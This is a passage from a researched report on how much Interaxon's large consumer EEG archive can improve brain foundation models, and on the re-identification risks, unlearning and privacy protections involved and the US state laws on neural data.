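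Labels made a much bigger difference. When the researchers added a little training on labels to the usual reconstruction task, kappa for imagined movement rose from 0.07 to 0.37 in people whose recordings were not in the encoder's training data. When they then continued training with reconstruction alone, the encoder lost most of that gain.

### Studies that found steady gains

The best evidence that more hours help comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. They pretrained the standard REVE encoder six times with the same training method, on amounts of data ranging from 600 to 30,000 hours. After fine-tuning, the average score rose with the amount of data. The total gain was 4.2 percentage points when they tested the model on new people, and 6.7 points when the labelled examples included other recordings from the people in the test.

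Those gains took fifty times as much data, so they average about 0.75 points per doubling for new people and 1.2 points for familiar ones. *CoMET* (2025) describes a similar pattern for another model, whose accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data, by about 0.9 points per doubling for imagined movement and 1.6 points for imagined speech. On a logarithmic curve, each further point requires much more data than the last. A developer who needed an extra 10,000 hours for one improvement would need an extra 20,000 for the next one of the same size, then 40,000.

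Other developers report gains over smaller ranges. In *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained their model, INCEPT, on between 10% and 100% of about 11,000 hours of recordings. Its scores kept rising with more data, but by smaller amounts, which they call "partial saturation". Extra data helped more with recognising emotions than with identifying depression. The depression recordings matched the electrode layout of the training data and the emotion recordings did not, so a smaller training set may already have been enough for identifying depression.

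Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BrainRVQ*, saw no clear levelling off in performance between 1,000 and 9,000 hours of recordings. Their model's AUROC for mental workload rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and its kappa for imagined movement rose from 0.32 to 0.39. But they tested workload on four people and imagined movement on two, so one unusual person could change either result considerably.

*CodeBrain* (2025) covers the same range of hours and includes sleep staging, where performance improved steadily up to 9,000 hours. It also improved steadily up to 9,000 hours on one emotion dataset, but levelled off after 5,000 on another. *CSBrain* (2025) reports consistent improvement from 10 to 9,000 hours, but still calls the amount of EEG needed for a large foundation model an open question.

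Some gains reported as scaling come from bigger models instead of more recordings. In *PRiSE-EEG* (2026), a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 1.4 points for sleep staging and 2.3 points for emotion recognition. Chen and colleagues compared 30 published models and found no consistent advantage for larger ones, but the models differed in design and training data, which could hide a benefit from size.

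Most of these teams tested their own models on two or three tasks, and developers have good reason to publish results showing that their models improve with more recordings. Chen and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they tested someone else's model on a much wider range of tasks.

### Why the results differ

At the rate Chen and colleagues measured for new people, going from 222 to 23,164 hours of recordings should add about five points, but the Paris team found a gain of about one point at most.

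Fine-tuning probably explains part of the gap. Chen, Dou and Cui all fine-tuned the whole encoder, while the Paris team left it unchanged. Extra pretraining might make an encoder easier to adapt without making its output easier to classify with a simple classifier. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this. Encoders pretrained on more data needed smaller changes to their weights during fine-tuning, yet their output changed more.

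The Paris team checked whether fine-tuning would change their main result. On the standard REVE encoder, it raised kappa by 0.05 for the pretrained version and 0.06 for the untrained one, which left the gap between them about the same. That check compared pretraining with no pretraining, so it doesn't settle whether a fine-tuned encoder would gain from more hours. *LaBraM at Scale* counts against this explanation, because its encoders stopped improving even with fine-tuning.

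Model size could matter too. The Paris team varied the hours of training data for an encoder with 12.7 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues for one with 69 million. The formula from *LaBraM at Scale* would put the best amount of data at about 28,000 hours for the smaller encoder and 46,000 for the larger. That fits Chen's curve, which was still rising at 30,000 hours, but it can't explain why the smaller encoder levelled off at 222 hours.

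Another possible reason is that the Paris team built their smaller training sets by sampling uniformly from the Temple archive. A typical recording there lasts about an hour, so 222 hours would come from around 200 patients if the team sampled whole recordings, and from thousands if they sampled short pieces. Either way, the sample was far more varied than 222 hours from a handful of people. The team also gave every encoder the same amount of training, which meant about 210 passes through the 222-hour set but only two through the full archive. This is a fair comparison for a fixed amount of training, but an encoder might need more than two passes to benefit fully from a large dataset. When the team ran another version of REVE through the archive 43 times, its scores did not trend upward after the first pass, so too few passes probably isn't the main reason.

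The average also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Pretraining will look useful on a benchmark made up mostly of sleep and clinical tasks, and pointless on one full of event-related responses. A headband maker therefore learns more from results on the task its product will perform than from an average over 23 or 57 tasks.

### New people and extra nights

Extra hours can come from more people, more recordings of the same people, or new tasks and equipment. These sources don't help equally. Lu and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher when they were left unchanged after pretraining. The encoders also differed in other ways, so the number of datasets may not be the reason.

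*iBrain* (2026) trained a model on recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours brought only modest gains, which became smaller after 2,000 hours. The paper suggests that recordings from the same person and session repeat much of the same information. The same argument should apply to scalp recordings, although they are noisier.

In *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, Bomatter and Gouk (2025) separately varied the number of people in the training data and the amount of data from each person. Adding people improved the models more than recording the same people for longer.

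The evidence for sleep is more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on labelled recordings, varying the number of people and the amount of data from each. The number of people mattered most for spotting abnormal hospital recordings, but for sleep staging, most of the networks depended more on the amount of data per person. When the researchers held the total amount of sleep data fixed for one network, using 10 people with 700 windows each or 35 people with 200 each made little difference.

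This may be because a single night contains examples of all five sleep stages, whereas a patient's recording is either normal or abnormal, so a developer needs recordings from many patients to train a model to tell the two apart. But Mauricio and colleagues used at most about one night per person, so their results can't show how much a model gains from another night when a customer has already recorded many.

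A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea. Suppose a share ρ of the variation in some measurement comes from stable differences between people, and the rest changes from night to night. For estimating the average across a population, n nights from one person are worth as much as this many nights from different people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the Muse age study, about four-fifths of the variation in estimated brain age during sleep was stable. With ρ at 0.8, 200 nights from one person are worth only 1.25 nights from different people. Repeated nights would help more if the measurement varied more from night to night; with ρ at 0.2, the same 200 would be worth about five. Training a neural network is more complicated than estimating an average, but the formula shows how quickly extra nights from the same person can become less useful when people differ in stable ways.

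Recordings of one customer over many nights are much more useful for tracking that customer than for improving a general encoder, so the value of a longitudinal archive depends on which of the two the company wants to do.

### What the results mean for headbands

None of these studies pretrained a model on millions of hours of four-channel home recordings. The largest collection in these studies, Molecule, has about 0.5% as many hours as Interaxon's archive. Interaxon's reported training set of about 50,000 hours is within the range the studies covered, and is larger than the amounts *LaBraM at Scale* estimated to be best for its Base and Large encoders.

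An hour of headband recording has fewer channels, though. *LaBraM at Scale* used recordings with roughly 30 channels on average. If what matters is channel-hours (channels multiplied by hours), the estimated peaks would correspond to about 165,000 headband hours for the Base encoder and 300,000 for the Large one. Interaxon's training set would then be too small to reach either peak, but 1% to 2% of its archive would be enough.

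A more optimistic estimate assumes that every doubling of the data helps as much as it did for Chen and colleagues. Going from 50,000 hours to the whole archive of 16.7 million would double the data 8.4 times, which would raise accuracy by about six points for new people and ten for familiar ones. That would be a substantial improvement, but it requires the curve to continue for hundreds of times more data than anyone in these studies used. *LaBraM at Scale* predicts no improvement without a much larger model. Its formula gives about 40 quadrillion parameters for an encoder matched to 16.7 million hours, which mainly shows that the formula should not be extrapolated that far.

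The archive does have a greater variety of people than public collections. Muse had more than 500,000 users in 2021, about twenty times as many people as REVE's training data includes. If even a tenth of them recorded some nights of good-quality data, a model could learn from more people than any published encoder has.

The archive lacks variety in equipment and activity, since nearly everyone in it is meditating or sleeping with similar sensors in the same places. This would be a serious weakness in a general EEG model, but it matters much less for a model used only with Muse headbands, and may even help. The Paris team found that when the test recordings came from Temple, pretraining on other Temple recordings gave a kappa 0.09 higher than pretraining on a mixture of public datasets. A company's own recordings should likewise be the best pretraining data for its own product.

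Sleep is the most promising use, because pretraining helps most with it and headbands record the most hours of it. But the gain is likely to be limited. The Muse S already scores sleep nearly as well as human scorers, at least for fairly young adults. Mauricio and colleagues found that two to three hours of recordings from each of 35 people gave a sleep model more than 85% of the improvement available from a dataset of 118 people. Interaxon could also get many of the benefits of pretraining by calculating band strengths directly, without an archive of recordings. Larger improvements might still be possible for older people and patients, whose sleep current models score badly.

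The outlook for focus and calm scores is worse, because published encoders gain less on most tasks of this kind and extra hours don't solve the labelling problem. The large number of people in the archive would help most with estimating age or detecting disease, but Interaxon doesn't have the diagnoses that detecting disease would require.

A shortage of labelled recordings may limit all these uses more than a shortage of unlabelled ones. Chen and colleagues found that the average benefit of pretraining grew from 0.4% to 8.2% as they increased the share of labelled examples from 2% to 100%. Bitbrain's researchers found the opposite with sleep recordings from their headband, where pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. They had pretrained on home sleep recordings, so their encoder may have needed less adjustment than a general one.

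### An experiment that would settle the question

Interaxon could test the value of its archive by training the same encoder on different sets of recordings, varying the number of people and the number of nights separately. The table assumes eight hours of recording a night.

| Training set | People | Nights per person | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 625 | 10 | 50,000 |
| B | 6,250 | 1 | 50,000 |
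| C | 6,250 | 10 | 500,000 |
| D | 62,500 | 1 | 500,000 |
| E | 62,500 | 10 | 5 million |

Sets A and B have the same number of hours, as do C and D, so any difference in results within a pair would come from the mix of people and nights. Comparing B with C would show what nine more nights per person add, and comparing B with D would show what ten times as many people add. Set E would extend the test to a hundred times the size of Interaxon's reported training set.

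Every encoder should get the same amount of training, with some longer runs to check that this is enough for the largest sets of recordings. The company would need to repeat the experiment with at least two sizes of encoder, because a small one might stop improving with more hours of recordings while a large one kept improving. It would also need several runs of each, starting from different random weights, to tell a real difference of one point from chance.

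The test recordings should come from new people who wore the headband during polysomnography, with several technologists scoring each night. They should include people over 70 and people with sleep disorders, since an average over healthy 30-year-olds could hide the most useful improvements. For each training set, the researchers should report results with the encoder both unchanged and fine-tuned, alongside results from an untrained copy and a simple model that uses only classical features. If the simple model did as well as the encoder trained on set E, the extra hours would have added nothing to sleep staging. If scores rose from B to D but not from B to C, Interaxon would do better to add new customers to its training data than to add more nights from existing ones.

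## Whether brain recordings can be made anonymous or removed from a model

Interaxon removed names and email addresses from its customers' recordings before training on them. This makes the recordings harder to trace but doesn't necessarily make them anonymous, because people's EEGs differ in ways that can last for months or years. *EEG fingerprinting* (2020) reports identifying people "with very high accuracy" from the smooth background of the frequency spectrum, ignoring the rhythms that rise above it. Sleep recordings also contain individual patterns. *Individual Differences in Frequency and Topography of Slow and Fast Sleep Spindles* found a correlation of about 0.6 between two nights in how spindle-band activity was spread over each person's scalp.

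Someone with access to nameless recordings could try to match one to a known person, which requires another recording of that person with their name attached. They could also try to infer something private from a recording, such as an illness. Someone with access only to the trained model could try to recover information about the recordings it was trained on.

### Recognising people from their EEG

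Tech Times UK illustrates the risk with a small experiment that it attributes to Korea University. In *Individual identification based on resting-state EEG*, Choi, Choi and Hwang (2018) recorded 17 people while they repeatedly opened and closed their eyes. This changed their alpha waves in a pattern across electrodes and frequencies that differed from person to person. The researchers used these patterns to identify people with 88.4% average accuracy, compared with 6% by guessing.

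The experiment seems to have used one session per person, which makes recognition easier because the electrodes stay in the same place. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) cites an even earlier study with 99% accuracy among 102 people, but warns that performance can drop within days of the first recording.

Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, tested recognition over much longer periods, using 6,007 laboratory sessions from 345 people who were memorising words. They trained an encoder on 230 of the people to place recordings from the same person close together, then tested it on 100 others. The system accepts two recordings as a match if they are similar enough. The researchers report the equal error rate, the error rate at the similarity threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person.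 Guessing would give 50%.

| Electrodes | EEG to be matched | Compared with | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 1 second | First session | 10.3% |
| 93 | 4 seconds | First session | 6.2% |
| 4, at the Muse 2's positions | 1 second | First session | 18.2% |
| 4, at the Muse 2's positions | 4 seconds | First session | 13.1% |
| 4, at the Muse 2's positions | 4 seconds, from the third session | First two sessions | 6.4% |

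With all 93 electrodes, the one-second error rose from 6.7% after a day to 14.3% after a year. Four electrodes are clearly worse than 93, but extra recordings make up for much of the difference, and headband owners produce a lot of recordings. But the four-electrode results come from laboratory equipment with most of its channels left out, so they don't include the noise that a dry headband would pick up in a bedroom.

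The error also fell steadily as the training set included more people. Fallahi and colleagues estimate that training on recordings from a few thousand people, or up to 16,000 for some equipment, might bring the error close to the standards for commercial biometrics. Interaxon's archive may be one of the few collections with enough people to train such a system.

The most direct evidence from a real headband comes from Arctop, a company that wants to sell brain-based logins. For *Brain-based Authentication*, 49 people wore a Muse S at home for four sessions within a week. Arctop trained a classifier for each person on three sessions and tested it on the fourth, using ten-second recordings made while images flashed by. The classifiers wrongly accepted other people 9% of the time and wrongly rejected the right person 13% of the time. The test was made easier because each classifier had already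 trained on other recordings from the people it had to reject. Participants also watched the same kinds of images, whereas the Muse archive contains recordings of meditation and sleep.

Sleep recordings can also identify people. In *Capturing individual variation in children's electroencephalograms during nREM sleep*, a model identified the right child with an average success rate of up to 90%, even when it used a mixture of N1 and N2 sleep. But most research on EEG identification uses clinical or laboratory recordings, and Tech Times UK rightly notes that this research does not establish the same risk for Muse. The risk could be lower because Muse's signal is poorer, or higher because the archive has many nights from the same people.

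Interaxon could measure how anonymous its recordings are by checking how often a model matches recordings from the same customer made in different months. A model could link an owner's sessions even if it recognised the headband rather than the brain.

### From 17 people to a million

Finding one person becomes much harder as the number of candidates grows, because each added candidate could be a false match. Fallahi and colleagues measured how often their 93-electrode system missed the right person at three levels of strictness. The table applies those rates to larger pools, assuming four seconds of EEG and one earlier session from each candidate.

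| | 1% of strangers accepted | 0.1% accepted | 0.01% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the right person | 72% | 50% | 35% |
| Expected false matches among 17 people | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| Among 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Among 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The loosest setting usually finds the right person and nobody else among 17 people. Among a million, even the strictest setting produces about 100 false matches and misses the right person two times out of three. Someone picking a name at random from those matches would be right about 0.35% of the time. With better recordings (two earlier sessions and 16 seconds of EEG), the strictest setting finds the right person 80% of the time but still produces about 100 false matches.

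Other information can shrink the pool of candidates. If the recordings come with a birth year and sex, perhaps one in a hundred fits, which leaves 10,000 people and about one false match. A city or the dates on which someone used the headband could rule out that false match. Companies that share "de-identified" EEG therefore need to be careful about what other data they include with it.

*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in brain scans. In one study, researchers tried to match scans to photographs after software had removed the faces from the scans. They succeeded 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, but only 0.03% with 865,000.

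The 26 experts behind the consensus rated 34 kinds of brain data from 1 to 5 for two separate risks, singling someone out (telling their recording apart from others) and re-identification. Raw EEG scored 3 for singling out and 2 for re-identification, while the EEG power spectrum scored 4 and 2.5. The experts classed both as "distinctive", and classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans of the head as "identifiable". They complain that in many papers, researchers claim to "identify" people when they have only shown that brain recordings are distinctive.

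The main reason given for the low re-identification scores is that few databases link brain recordings to names. This argument is a good one for an outsider who downloads a research dataset, but it is weaker for a headband maker, which has customer accounts with recordings attached. If the headband maker Interaxon still keeps those linked recordings, it has the reference database that an outsider lacks, and so would anyone who stole the data or bought the company.

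### Inferring traits and attacking the model

A model can infer traits from a recording without linking it to a particular person. The Muse age model, for example, can estimate a sleeper's age without their name. Tech Times UK mentions research linking resting brain activity to personality and cognitive ability, and a paper suggesting that EEG may contain information about mental health and substance use. The evidence for headbands is more limited, but even a wrong inference could harm someone if an insurer or employer believed it.

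A company might try to reduce these risks by sharing only an encoder's output instead of the recordings. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested this with LaBraM and two other EEG foundation models. Simple decoders given only the output could partly recover the frequency spectrum of recordings from people they had not trained on. Age models use this kind of information. Adding random noise to the output made it harder to match people but left much of the spectral information. Tai did not reconstruct any waveforms.

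Attacks on training data usually start with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular recording was in the training set, perhaps by checking whether the model fits it unusually well. Tai's attacks on classifiers built on top of the encoders had an AUROC of between 50% and 70%, so they ranged from no better than chance to moderately successful. None of them tested whether someone's EEG had been in the encoders' original pretraining data. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining on heart recordings in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, and concluded that keeping the raw signals secret isn't enough to hide who took part.

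The harm from discovering that someone's recordings were in a training set depends on who else's were. Learning that someone's EEG helped train Interaxon's model reveals little more than that they used a Muse, but the same discovery about a model trained only on people with epilepsy would reveal a diagnosis.

Extracting whole recordings from an encoder looks much harder. Interaxon's 50,000 hours contain over 2,000 times as many numbers as the standard REVE model has parameters, so a model of that size could memorise only a tiny part of them. There is more reason for caution with models that generate signals, such as Zyphra's ZUNA, which uses a diffusion method. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that diffusion models and language models can reproduce some of their training examples. ZUNA's training data was public, but a company could train a similar model on customers'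 recordings.

### Why deletion doesn't reach the model

Deleting a customer's recordings from an archive does not change a model already trained on them. Each training step uses recordings from many people and builds on the steps before it. No single weight stores one customer's contribution, so engineers can't find and subtract it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, divide methods for removing data from a model into exact and approximate ones. The simplest exact method is to delete the recordings and retrain the model from scratch. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this impractical for models of any significant size, citing the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which took about 1.7 million processor-hours to train.

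That objection is much weaker for EEG models. REVE has about a thousandth as many parameters as that version of Llama 2, and the reported Muse training set is small. Interaxon could probably afford to collect deletion requests and retrain every few months.

A company could cut the cost of retraining further by splitting customers into groups, for example ten, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. A deletion request from one customer would then require retraining only one model. But ten requests from random customers would affect six or seven of the ten models on average, so the saving shrinks quickly. Each model would also learn from only a tenth of the customers, which could reduce accuracy.

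Retraining also has to cover everything built from the old model. If Interaxon trained an encoder on a customer's recordings, used it to build a sleep scorer, and then used the scorer to label nights for an age model, the recordings influenced all three. The company would also need to withdraw old copies, including any it had licensed to others.

De-identification can also make it harder to remove a customer's recordings, because the company has to know which ones are theirs. If it has destroyed every link between accounts and recordings, it can't find them without matching the EEG itself. Keeping a link would avoid this problem, but the recordings then wouldn't be anonymous to the company.

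Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of fully retraining it. For example, engineers might briefly train it to do worse on the deleted recordings while keeping its performance on the rest. This takes much less computation, but it's hard to show that it worked. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes all of a person's data from models that estimate how engaged someone is, compares the adjusted model with one retrained without that data. This is a sensible test for a research paper, but a company that used it would have to do the retraining it was trying to avoid.

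To check whether a customer's recordings have been removed from a model, a company could run a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether a person's data was used in training. These attacks often fail on EEG models even when the data was used, so a failed attack would be weak evidence of removal. One person among thousands may also change the model so little that the effect can't be distinguished from random variation between training runs. For a customer who wants certainty, retraining the model without their recordings is the only convincing option short of destroying it, which regulators can sometimes order.

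### Protections and their cost in accuracy

The simplest protection is to process the EEG on the customer's phone and never upload it. This need not reduce accuracy if the phone can run the same model as the server. Sleep scoring is a good candidate because the phone has all night to do it. The main drawback is that the company gets no new training data. Tai's results suggest that uploading the encoder's output instead would remove much of the privacy benefit.

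Federated learning lets a company train on recordings that stay on customers' devices. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changed weights. The server averages the weights from all the phones, usually counting phones with more data more heavily, and sends out the new model for another round. Phones that each hold one person's EEG would produce very different updates, which can slow training and make the final model less accurate.

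The updates that phones send to the server can also reveal something about the recordings behind them. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the combined update from many phones, but the finished model can still leak information about the recordings it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) showed that an attacker could infer whether a particular brain scan had been used to train a model, both with and without federated training.

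Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single person can change the result very much. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, while δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. At an ε of 0.5, replacing one person's data can make a result at most about 1.6 times as likely, ignoring δ. At an ε of 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, a very weak guarantee.

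In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) of the University of South-Eastern Norway tried to anonymize 122 hospital recordings from 17 patients, five of whom had epilepsy. They reduced each patient's EEG to 363 numbers, such as the strength of each band in each channel, and limited their combined size, so that a typical number was no larger than about 0.1. Even at an ε of 10, the method added noise with a standard deviation of 2.0, about 19 times that size.

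The noise destroyed nearly all the useful information. Balanced accuracy at detecting epilepsy fell from 67.5% to 50%, because the classifier labelled every patient as epileptic. A second kind of noise lowered it to 34%, even though the researchers had added too little to meet the formal definition. The original classifier was already weak. It got 12 of 17 patients right, the same number it would have got by labelling nobody as epileptic. Press coverage quotes the paper's warning about re-identification, but Sadiq and Toorani gave that warning as the motivation for their study and did not test whether anyone could re-identify the patients, before or after adding noise.

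This is close to the worst case for differential privacy, because the noise had to hide each patient's numbers separately. A company that needs only an average over many people can add far less noise. For an average over 50,000 people, the same guarantee would need noise of 0.00004 per number. Training a model would need more noise than this, because it uses thousands of such averages and each one weakens the overall guarantee. Still, a headband maker with hundreds of thousands of customers is much better placed to use differential privacy than a hospital with 17 patients.

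Another approach is to alter the EEG so that different people's recordings look more alike. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested this in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, using two 20-channel sessions from each of 54 people imagining hand movements. Without protection, their best attack, trained on one session, matched short stretches of the other to the right person 90.8% of the time. They then adjusted each person's recordings so that the relationships between channels had the same average as in the whole group, and a similar spread. The best attack's accuracy fell to 9.9%, against 1.9% for guessing, while accuracy at recognising the imagined movement fell only from 65.1% to 63.0%.

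On a dataset of nine people, the same method reduced performance by 7 points. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested only five attacks, all based on relationships between channels, so a different kind of attack might do better. Their method also keeps only frequencies from 8 to 30 Hz, so it would remove the slow waves that define deep sleep. It evens out the same channel relationships that the Muse age model relies on, so it would probably make age harder to predict, which a customer might welcome but a company hoping to sell brain-age estimates would not.

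Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, designed a network that rewrites sleep recordings so that they are harder to trace to a person but still work for sleep staging. They report a substantial reduction in re-identification. A headband maker could use a method like this to share recordings for a known purpose. It is less suited to training a foundation model, because the company would have to decide in advance which information future users will need.

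## What privacy policies and laws allow companies to do with brain data

What a company may do with its customers' EEG recordings depends on the terms they accepted and the law where they live. As of December 2026, most companies' terms give them a lot of freedom. Several American states explicitly protect neural data, but their laws generally exempt recordings that a company has properly de-identified. It is often unclear whether a headband maker may train AI on recordings that haven't been properly de-identified.

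### What the policies permit

The *Science* investigation covered 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly ruled out selling the data, according to Tech Times UK. More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to any company that bought them. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only visitors to their websites, and four had no privacy policy.

Of the 57 companies, 42 had privacy policies that covered their customers' brain data, and 15, more than a quarter, did not. If "more than two-thirds" refers to all 57, at least 39 companies allowed data transfers to a new owner, which could be nearly all of the 42. Such clauses are routine in privacy policies, but headband makers are sometimes acquired, as Dreem was by Beacon Biosignals.

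The other 51 companies' policies don't rule out selling brain data. That doesn't mean the companies sell it, but customers have no promise to rely on if a company later runs short of money.

The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for laws on brain data, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology online. Its 2024 report, *Safeguarding Brain Data*, found that 29 of them appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Only 12 let customers withdraw consent and request deletion, according to The Digital Speaker's *Mind Your Data*.

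The two reviews covered different questions and different companies, so they can't show whether policies improved between 2024 and 2026. They also measured what companies reserve the right to do, which may be much more than they actually do, since lawyers often draft broad terms to keep options open. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) found similarly broad terms in wellness apps, whose policies were ambiguous and reserved rights to secondary uses of the recordings.

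According to Bradbury, Interaxon's policy has disclosed AI training since the investigation, while Emotiv reportedly asks customers to opt in. Interaxon would therefore use data from a customer who never reads the terms, while Emotiv would leave it out.

Under an older form of consent, used in Emotiv's 2025 policy, one click at registration could cover the headset, the cloud storage and the company's later use of the EEG data. Emotiv wrote, "We seek and record your consent to these terms when you sign up," and those terms included agreement to the privacy policy.

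### Whether consent to research covers a commercial model

The customers in the Muse age study had accepted a July 2020 privacy policy that allowed scientific research. It isn't clear which version of the policy covered the 50,000 hours of recordings used to train Interaxon's foundation model. If it was the 2020 version, Interaxon would have to argue that building the model counted as scientific research or fell under another general permission, such as improving its services.

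The research argument has some merit. Interaxon's scientists have presented related work to other researchers, and according to the preamble to the EU's data protection law, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include privately funded work and technological development. Many useful studies would be impossible if every company project counted as purely commercial.

The 2020 policy seems a reasonable basis for the age study but a weak one for the foundation model. Other scientists could examine the age study's published method and results. Interaxon has published no comparable account of its foundation model, which it offers to developers as part of a commercial platform. A customer could gladly help scientists study ageing and still object to providing data for a commercial product for free.

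Customers had to accept the policy to use the headband. European law generally doesn't treat consent as freely given when customers must agree to data uses that a service doesn't need in order to get the service. A headband has to process EEG to score sleep, but it can do so without adding the recording to a training set.

### Neural data in US state law

HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, applies to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it rarely covers data from consumer headbands. States have tried to fill this gap mainly by adding neural data to the "sensitive" categories in their consumer privacy laws (Collins, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, 2026). Colorado and California did this in 2024 and Connecticut in 2025. Montana instead amended its genetic privacy law, which requires express consent. Vermont and Delaware followed in 2026.

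California's definition of neural data covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", as quoted in a California State Senate fact sheet. It excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a stress score based on heart rate wouldn't count. Connecticut's and Vermont's definitions cover only the central nervous system. All three definitions include EEG because it measures brain activity.

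Colorado's law has a further condition that could exclude most headbands. It protects neural data as a kind of "biological data", which must be used, or intended for use, to identify someone. A company that only scores sleep could argue that it doesn't identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* discusses how hard it is to write a definition that is neither too broad nor too narrow.

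The table summarises the five consumer privacy laws.

| State | In force | De-identified recordings | Training on other recordings | Sale of other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Exempt | Needs consent if the data is for identification | Needs consent if the data is for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Exempt | Allowed, though customers can limit some uses | Allowed unless the customer opts out |
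| Connecticut | July 2026 | Exempt | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Exempt | Needs consent | Banned unless strictly necessary for the product |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Exempt | Needs consent and must be reasonably necessary for the original purpose | Needs separate consent |

"De-identified" has a stricter meaning in these laws than in most company announcements. A company must make sure nobody can reasonably link the data to a person, publicly promise not to try, and bind anyone who receives the data to the same promise. If Interaxon can still look up which recordings belong to which account, a regulator could reasonably argue that they were never legally de-identified. The evidence that people's EEGs are distinctive would strengthen that argument.

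### Training and sale under the state laws

Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, told Route Fifty in *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that the Colorado, California and Montana laws were intended to protect the data itself, not to regulate algorithms that use it. The laws weren't written with brain foundation models in mind.

Vermont's law restricts training more than most laws do. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company must have the customer's consent, and the use must also be "reasonably necessary" for the company's original purpose in collecting the data. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so a sign-up click like the one in Emotiv's 2025 policy wouldn't be enough.

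Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, sees a credible argument that the maker of a focus-training app could use its customers' EEG to improve the app. Training models for outside companies or licensing the data to drug researchers would be much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, Interaxon could probably defend using sleep recordings to improve its sleep scores. It would have a weaker case for using the recordings to build a general model that other developers could adapt to detect cognitive decline.

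A company might try to get around the limit by telling customers at the start that it is collecting their EEG partly to train AI for others. Cooley considers this a far more difficult question. If courts accepted this, the limit would require little more than disclosure, because a company could make almost any use "necessary" by listing it as a purpose.

Connecticut's 2025 amendment also requires privacy notices to disclose whether a company uses personal data to train large language models. *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) lists most of the amendment as effective from July 2026. A headset maker could argue that this disclosure requirement doesn't apply to a model trained on EEG, even one it calls a Large Brain Model.

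California rejected tighter rules twice in 2026. One bill would have allowed companies to use neural data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose for which they collected it, and required them to delete it afterwards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 44 (Umberg)*, 2025). That would have seriously restricted the training of general models, but the bill died in February (CalMatters, *SB 44*, 2025). A second bill would have banned the sale or sharing of sensitive personal information, including neural data. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026).

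California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that widens the right to deletion. Californians can already ask a company to delete information it collected from them, and they will also be able to ask it to delete information about them that it got elsewhere, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This could matter if one company makes the headphones and another receives the EEG.

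Deleting a recording does not delete the model trained on it. In 2024, California amended its privacy law to make clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. That could cover a model that generates brainwave data and reproduces someone's recording, but probably not one that outputs only the sleep stage for each short segment of a recording.

Delaware has the strictest limits on selling data. Its new law bans selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for a product the customer requested, according to Consumer Reports. The law also covers inferences from other data when a company uses them to reveal something in a sensitive category, as Delaware News reports in *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. A diagnosis inferred from a night of EEG could therefore have the same protection as the recording.

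### Who the state laws cover and who enforces them

Vermont's law applies to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermont consumers in a year, whatever its revenue. That threshold is fairly high for a niche product in a small state, though Cooley describes it as low. Vermont has about 650,000 residents, so a headband maker would need roughly one in 215 of them as customers. The same share nationwide would be about 1.6 million people. Interaxon's Muse headband had just over 500,000 users worldwide in 2021, so even Interaxon might not have reached the threshold then. Connecticut has no such minimum for companies that process sensitive data.

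Under the Vermont law, a company could also acquire an entire archive of recordings through a merger or acquisition without the separate consent needed to buy the recordings alone. It would still have to follow the rules on processing them.

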